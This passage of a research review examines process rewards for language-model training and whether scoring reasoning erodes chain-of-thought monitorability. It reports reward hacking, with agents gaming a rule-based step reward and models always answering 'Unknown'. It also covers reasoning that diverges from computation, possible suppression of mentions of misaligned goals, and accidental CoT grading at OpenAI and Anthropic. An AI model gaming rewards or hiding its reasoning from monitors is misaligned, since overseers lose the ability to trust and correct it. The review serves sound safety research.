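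Results varied by benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, more than half of the average gain over outcome reward came from a medical calculation benchmark, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On a benchmark of general health questions, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%.

### Learning when every attempt fails

Process rewards can also speed up learning on tasks that a model almost never completes. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the first round of training, all eight rollouts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks, so the outcome reward provided no information about how to do those tasks.

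Their method, DM-PRM, asks an outside model called Jev whether each step made progress. Jev returns a probability q, which the program turns into a credit:

credit = (q − mean(q)) / max(std(q), 0.1)

The program calculates the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the group. It multiplies each step's credit by a weight and adds the result to the ordinary advantage. In a group of attempts at a household task with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25, opening the microwave at q = 0.8 would get a credit of +2.0, and repeating an earlier action at q = 0.05 would get −1.0. The model can therefore learn from both steps even though every attempt failed.

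The researchers also added DM-PRM to GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already give steps different credit by comparing the outcomes of rollouts that pass through the same situations. The table shows the share of tasks completed at the end of training.

| Training | Household, familiar rooms | Household, new rooms | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
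| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The agent trained with GRPO and DM-PRM reached 80% success on household tasks after 70 rounds. GiGPO needed 120 rounds, and GRPO alone did not reach 80% within 150. But in familiar rooms, adding DM-PRM to GiGPO lowered success on tasks with two objects from 81.1% to 67.8%.

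On household tasks, the type of step explained several times more of the variation in Jev's scores than the attempt's success or failure did. The scores therefore did more than repeat the outcome, even though Jev also receives the outcome before it scores the steps.

### Process rewards that failed

Scoring individual steps is not enough if the scores don't reflect progress on the task. As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a simple rule that gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. After 60 rounds, the agent trained with this rule completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% with Jev's scores. It had learned to look around, examine objects and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but did not advance the task. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences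 are large.

Even training on Jev's scores can lead an agent to skip a necessary step. An untrained shopping agent often buys the wrong product, so its purchases get low scores and its searches get high ones. When the researchers compared all steps together, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it cannot complete a task without buying something. They solved this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. They could spot the problem before training because purchases already scored below the average step.

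Rewarding consistency can also fail to make answers more accurate. In *GRPO-CARE*, the vision-language model with the most consistent reasoning was less accurate than one trained without a consistency reward.

### Making outcome reward work on hard problems

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* reports several ways other than a process reward to help a model learn when it rarely succeeds. In one of the paper's two tasks, the model reads statements about the prices of restaurant dishes and has to work out one price through a chain of 5 to 14 equations. In half of the problems, a necessary equation is missing and the right answer is "Unknown".

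Under ordinary GRPO, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which gave them 50% accuracy without solving anything. The 3-billion-parameter model started with 0.7% accuracy on solvable problems and 18.9% on unsolvable ones. If success were equally likely on every problem of a type, a group of five rollouts would contain a right answer about 3% of the time for solvable problems and 65% for unsolvable ones. Almost all the early reward would then go to "Unknown" answers, including those given without checking whether a solution existed. Both of Wen and colleagues' conditions fail here, because most solvable problems produce no useful groups and an unsupported "Unknown" often succeeds on unsolvable ones.

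Other changes to the training worked much better:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Imitating correct derivations | 53.7% | 17.8% | 66.5% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 51.3% | 52.5% | 61.4% |
| GRPO on easier problems first | 94.1% | 50.0% | 97.1% |
| GRPO with a correct derivation in each group | 65.7% | 60.6% | 99.3% |

Starting with easier problems made outcome reward effective for the two larger models, without any process reward. The choice of easier problems mattered, since the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded after practising on problems with five prices but failed after practising on problems with eight.

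The last row is the paper's own method, ANCHOR, which adds a correct derivation to the five rollouts on each problem. If all five rollouts are wrong, the derivation gets an advantage of +2.24 and each rollout gets −0.45. The group's training signal then comes from a worked example rather than from scoring the model's own steps. Both remedies kept the outcome reward, so the failure of outcome rewards on hard problems does not by itself show that a model needs a process reward.

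### How much of the gain comes from scoring the process?

Unlike outcome rewards, process rewards give different steps different credit, and they often bring in knowledge from another model. Either difference could raise accuracy by itself.

GiGPO helps to separate the two, because it gives steps different credit using only outcomes. On household tasks in familiar rooms, it gained 20.0 points over GRPO, compared with 23.7 for GRPO with DM-PRM. In new rooms the gains were 22.9 and 29.2 points, and on shopping tasks 7.0 and 13.1. So by the end of training, finer credit from outcomes alone could achieve between about half and five sixths of the improvement seen with DM-PRM. Jev's scores made a bigger difference early on. After 60 rounds, in single runs, GiGPO had reached 44.3% in familiar rooms, against 72.1% for GRPO with DM-PRM.

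The role of a stronger teacher is harder to measure. The process reward model in *GRACE* learned from the judgements of models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, and *FaithMed* used a Gemini model as its judge. Jev is a closed model whose training data Fan and colleagues do not know. In each case, the process-trained model had outside judgements that the outcome-trained model did not. A signal based on a strong teacher also inherits the teacher's flaws, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out.

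*FaithMed* offers a partial test, because Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison after training the models to imitate successful solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Without this imitation training, adding the step-level reward to outcome reward raised the smaller model's score by 6.8 points and the larger one's by 4.7. With it, the gains were 1.1 points (46.0% to 47.1%) and 2.1 points (57.4% to 59.5%). Worked examples from a strong model therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit as a step reward, but not all of it, since both models did best with the step-level reward and no imitation.

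Extra computing is unlikely to explain DM-PRM's results. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time, and runs on household tasks finished sooner than GRPO runs because the agent needed fewer steps. Extra computing is harder to rule out in *GRACE* and *FaithMed*. Both compared training runs with the same number of steps, but neither gave the outcome-trained model additional rollouts to match the computing used by the judge. More rollouts would give that model a better chance of finding a right answer on hard problems, where the process reward has its clearest advantage.

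## Whether scoring the reasoning makes it less reliable as evidence

A process reward can make a model's solutions more complete and easier to check. The main objection is that it may also make the written reasoning less reliable as evidence of how the model works. If a model writes 96 − 15 = 81 and 81 ÷ 9 = 9 because a judge rewards such lines, a reader can still check the arithmetic, but the lines may reveal little about how the model arrived at 9.

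### The objection

The argument has three premises:

1. People read a model's reasoning to learn how it reached an answer or what it is about to do.
2. A reward on text makes high-scoring text more likely, whether or not the text describes what the model computed.
3. On some tasks, the text that scores best cannot describe the computation that earns the outcome reward.

On those tasks, the two rewards together favour a model whose reasoning does not match its computation.

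*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It describes the method as imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI uses such monitoring to support its safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

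The second premise follows from how GRPO works, because the score depends only on what the judge can read. If one model works out 9 and another recalls it, but both write the same three calculations, they earn the same coverage score.

The last premise is disputed because it holds for some rewards and not others. Researchers have seen models' reasoning diverge from their behaviour under such pressure, including in a small training run described in a Google safety card that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

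### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a way to predict, before training, which rewards will cause this problem. They split the total reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever work produces a good output, while the other part shapes the wording of the chain of thought.

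The reward for reasoning and the reward for output are aligned if writing high-scoring reasoning requires computation that improves the output. They are orthogonal if some text can score well and still describe the model's computation accurately. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can still describe everything it does. The rewards are in conflict if no text that scores well can describe the computation that the output requires.

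Process supervision rewards sound steps and penalises flawed ones, and Kaufmann and colleagues put it in the aligned class. A model normally has to subtract correctly to write a correct subtraction, and the result helps it find the answer.

The researchers tested the framework, which classes rewards as in conflict, orthogonal or aligned, on a task in which a model follows a sequence of coin flips and reports the coin's final state. Each state depends on the one before, so writing them down helps the model keep track. A monitor then reads the reasoning to see whether it concerns coins. One reward penalised length so strongly that the model used abbreviations whose meaning was no longer clear to a reader. Monitorability fell under the rewards classed as in conflict and stayed high under the others. The pattern was the same in a second task, which involved writing code.

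The conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to language models' strong tendency to reason openly, and think it may explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of monitorability under pressure that should have reduced it.

The framework assumes that the reasoning is transparent before training, and it mainly covers cases where the model does its essential computation in the chain of thought. Kaufmann and colleagues base this assumption on the observation that current models tend to write down all the critical steps of difficult problems. It is much less well supported for easy problems, where a model may not need to write anything.

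### Where a penalty for skipped steps fits

Which class a skip penalty falls into depends on how the model gets its answer. If the model needs 96 and 81 to find 9, a reward for writing them is aligned with the outcome reward. The alignment is doubtful if the model already knows the answer and can write the steps afterwards, as some of the models in earlier sections could. This is an inference from the framework, not an experimental result on skip penalties. The table applies it to the pen problem.

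| Reward on the reasoning | Model works out 9 | Model recalls 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Write in capital letters | Orthogonal | Orthogonal |
| Write no more than three words | In conflict | Orthogonal |
| Include the three correct calculations | Aligned | Orthogonal |
| Include them and write nothing unsupported | Aligned | In conflict |

A model that recalls the answer 9 can satisfy a plain coverage reward honestly by writing "I remember that the answer is 9" and then deriving it. The coverage reward neither encourages nor penalises that admission, but a reward that also penalises unsupported sentences does penalise it. The checker that Nie and colleagues used would probably flag a statement about the model's own memory as unsupported. Developers could avoid this penalty by telling the judge to ignore statements about where an answer came from.

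The doubtful case may also be common among the rollouts a skip penalty is meant to correct. On problems where Mang and colleagues' model had produced miracle steps, its best guesses without reasoning usually included the right answer. When every answer in a group is right, the skip penalty alone determines the update. Such groups are most common on easy problems, which a model is also most likely to answer from memory.

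A developer could respond by measuring, before training, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer without reasoning, as Li and colleagues do in their work on length penalties. The skip penalty would then apply only to problems where this probability is low. The penalty would be aligned more often, but the model could keep skipping steps on every problem it had memorised.

### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

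OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally scored the reasoning of released models. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning, but an automated search of its training runs found that it had broken the policy. OpenAI disclosed the results in May 2026 in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

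OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, saw an early draft and assessed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, the graders were language models that read and scored rollouts, and those that could see the reasoning handled 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

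OpenAI's evidence includes grades that did not change measurably when a grader could see the reasoning, and a monitorability score that stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*. Like the one Xiong and colleagues used, it multiplies a monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that detects 90% of the cases with some property and clears 80% of those without it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

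Redwood regards this as moderately strong evidence against a large effect. It says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had because of the accident. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't read it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If slightly different prompts change 3% of grades, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect from reading the reasoning. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens. One per cent of the affected 1.5% would then be 1.5 billion tokens, which could be enough to change how a model reasons.

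A rare kind of statement could also disappear without affecting the score. Suppose the reasoning mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers its score only in those. That is 15 in every million rollouts overall (Redwood's post gives ten times as many, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed something like this.

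OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties tested, but points out that other properties may change at different rates.

Anthropic's exposure was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, reporting that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error with Opus 4.6 involved less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also discusses the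 subject, and Zvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises that part as exposing the reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

Redwood argues that simple checks would have caught the larger error. Inspecting the reward function's input for 100 random rollouts would have had an over 99.9% chance of revealing at least one exposed chain of thought if 8% of rollouts were affected, and about a 1% chance if 0.01% were. For testing on a larger scale, Redwood suggests altering only the reasoning in a rollout and seeing whether the reward changes.

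These accidents don't show whether a deliberate skip penalty would be safe or harmful. A skip penalty can score the reasoning in every rollout, rather than in 1.5% or 8% of them, and its effect on the reward is large by design. But it pushes the model to write out calculations that a reader wants to see, whereas a general grader may penalise anything in the reasoning.

OpenAI has kept its policy against grading reasoning because it expects that strong enough pressure on the reasoning would reduce monitorability. It has published the scoring code and most of the datasets from its monitorability tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). A developer who uses a skip penalty could run these tests before and after training with it.

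### Models that need fewer written steps

The framework favours a skip penalty when the model needs the steps to find the answer, but better models need them less often. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how the way developers build a model affects its ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what its reasoning looks like.

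The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell. The base model is the network before any reinforcement learning, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1 / N) · Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model's perplexity is 4 if it gives each token a probability of 1/4, and 2 if it gives each a probability of 1/2. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because lower perplexity generally goes with better performance. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning.

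OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence and reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without reasoning.

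In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues expressed this ability in terms of human working time. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and had them answer without writing any reasoning first. They then estimated how long each question takes a person, and fitted a curve to find the time at which a model succeeds on half the questions. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

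The pen problem takes most adults well under three minutes, so a frontier model could probably solve it without writing anything. A penalty for skipping the subtraction would then reward steps that the model does not need. If the trend continues, models will probably be able to solve ten-minute problems without written steps about 650 days after the GPT-5.5 measurement, or 290 to 1,200 days after it given the confidence interval. A skip penalty would then be clearly aligned on fewer problems. This is again an inference, since neither OpenAI nor Ward and colleagues trained models with such a penalty.

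The inference is limited because Ward and colleagues measure what a model can do without writing, which may differ from what it does when free to write. They note that some models write out reasoning they don't need. Their figure is also a lower bound, because models may do badly when forced to give unusually short answers. The small models in most studies of process rewards can presumably do less without written reasoning than GPT-5.5. A skip penalty that is aligned for a model of 4 billion parameters may therefore not be aligned for a much larger one trained on the same problems.

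Leaving the reasoning unscored does not stop models from becoming harder to monitor. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors and said that direct pressure on the reasoning was not the cause. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make frontier models monitorable and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

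### Scoring only the delivered solution

Many models write private reasoning first and then a separate solution for the user. A developer can have the judge score only the solution for completeness, without showing it the private reasoning that monitors read. This gives users who want to check the solution most of the benefit of a skip penalty, because they still get every step.

When the coverage score measures only the delivered solution, the algorithm has to apply the coverage advantage only to that solution's tokens, or it will penalise good reasoning for a bad write-up. Suppose four rollouts all contain the three calculations in their private reasoning and give the right answer, but one delivered solution includes only the first calculation. The coverage scores are 1, 1, 1 and 1/3, so that rollout gets an advantage of −1.73. Ordinary GRPO applies this advantage to every token, including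 the private reasoning.

Even then, the reasoning and the output are not fully separate, because the same parameters produce both. Redwood notes that training on outputs can carry over to the reasoning, and thinks this plausibly affects monitorability more than OpenAI's accidental grading. The separation is weaker still if a model does not clearly distinguish its private reasoning from its output. A Redwood researcher guesses that this is a major reason why Anthropic's models write less of their thinking in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, because they sometimes think in the output, where graders can see it.

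### Other replies

Another reply is that reasoning is unreliable evidence even when it is not scored. Training on answers alone left some of Yu and colleagues' models with reasoning that contributed almost nothing, and the early gains in monitorability that Xiong and colleagues observed depended strongly on the data. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) also proves that training on verifiable answers allows the wording of the reasoning to drift without limit from ordinary language, while training on examples does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared on new kinds of task, where the base model could not already produce the target behaviour.

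However, Koller also proves that any limit on the drift limits the expected reward, which complicates the case for scoring the reasoning. A reward for readable steps may therefore reduce accuracy on the hardest tasks, where a model most needs to write its reasoning down.

Some rewards on reasoning are designed to make it easier to monitor. The information reward of Anwar and colleagues, which favours reasoning that predicts the output, helped a monitor detect cheating, so rewarding reasoning does not always make it worse evidence. This result may not apply to a penalty for skipped steps, which does not reward reasoning for predicting the output.

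Current models may also have difficulty controlling their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 models on instructions about how to reason, and the models complied in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. This fits the finding by Kaufmann and colleagues that conflicting rewards are hard to optimise. But a model that cannot follow an instruction may still learn the same behaviour over thousands of updates, and OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can increase this kind of control. A skip penalty also requires very little control, because models already write out standard derivations well.

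Redwood distinguishes a model's tendency to write down its thinking from its need to do so, and expects training on the reasoning to change mostly the tendency. On that view, if a model cannot solve a problem without writing, its reasoning should remain informative even under a process reward, because it still has to write the essential steps somewhere. Reasoning about easy problems would become less informative first.

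A developer can also use a judge's verdicts without turning them into a reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, a method for models that cheat on tasks. When a monitor flags a rollout, GRAFT confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. The flagged rollout keeps its reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the monitor. Removing the parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitor missed.

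The same idea might work for skipped steps. If a checker flagged rollout B, its advantage of +0.58 would change only the removable parameters, and removing those parameters would ideally remove the habit of jumping to the answer. Hu and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments used small models and simple monitors. The method would also depend on whether training can isolate skipping in this way. If the model had memorised the answer, it could still produce it after the developers removed the extra parameters.
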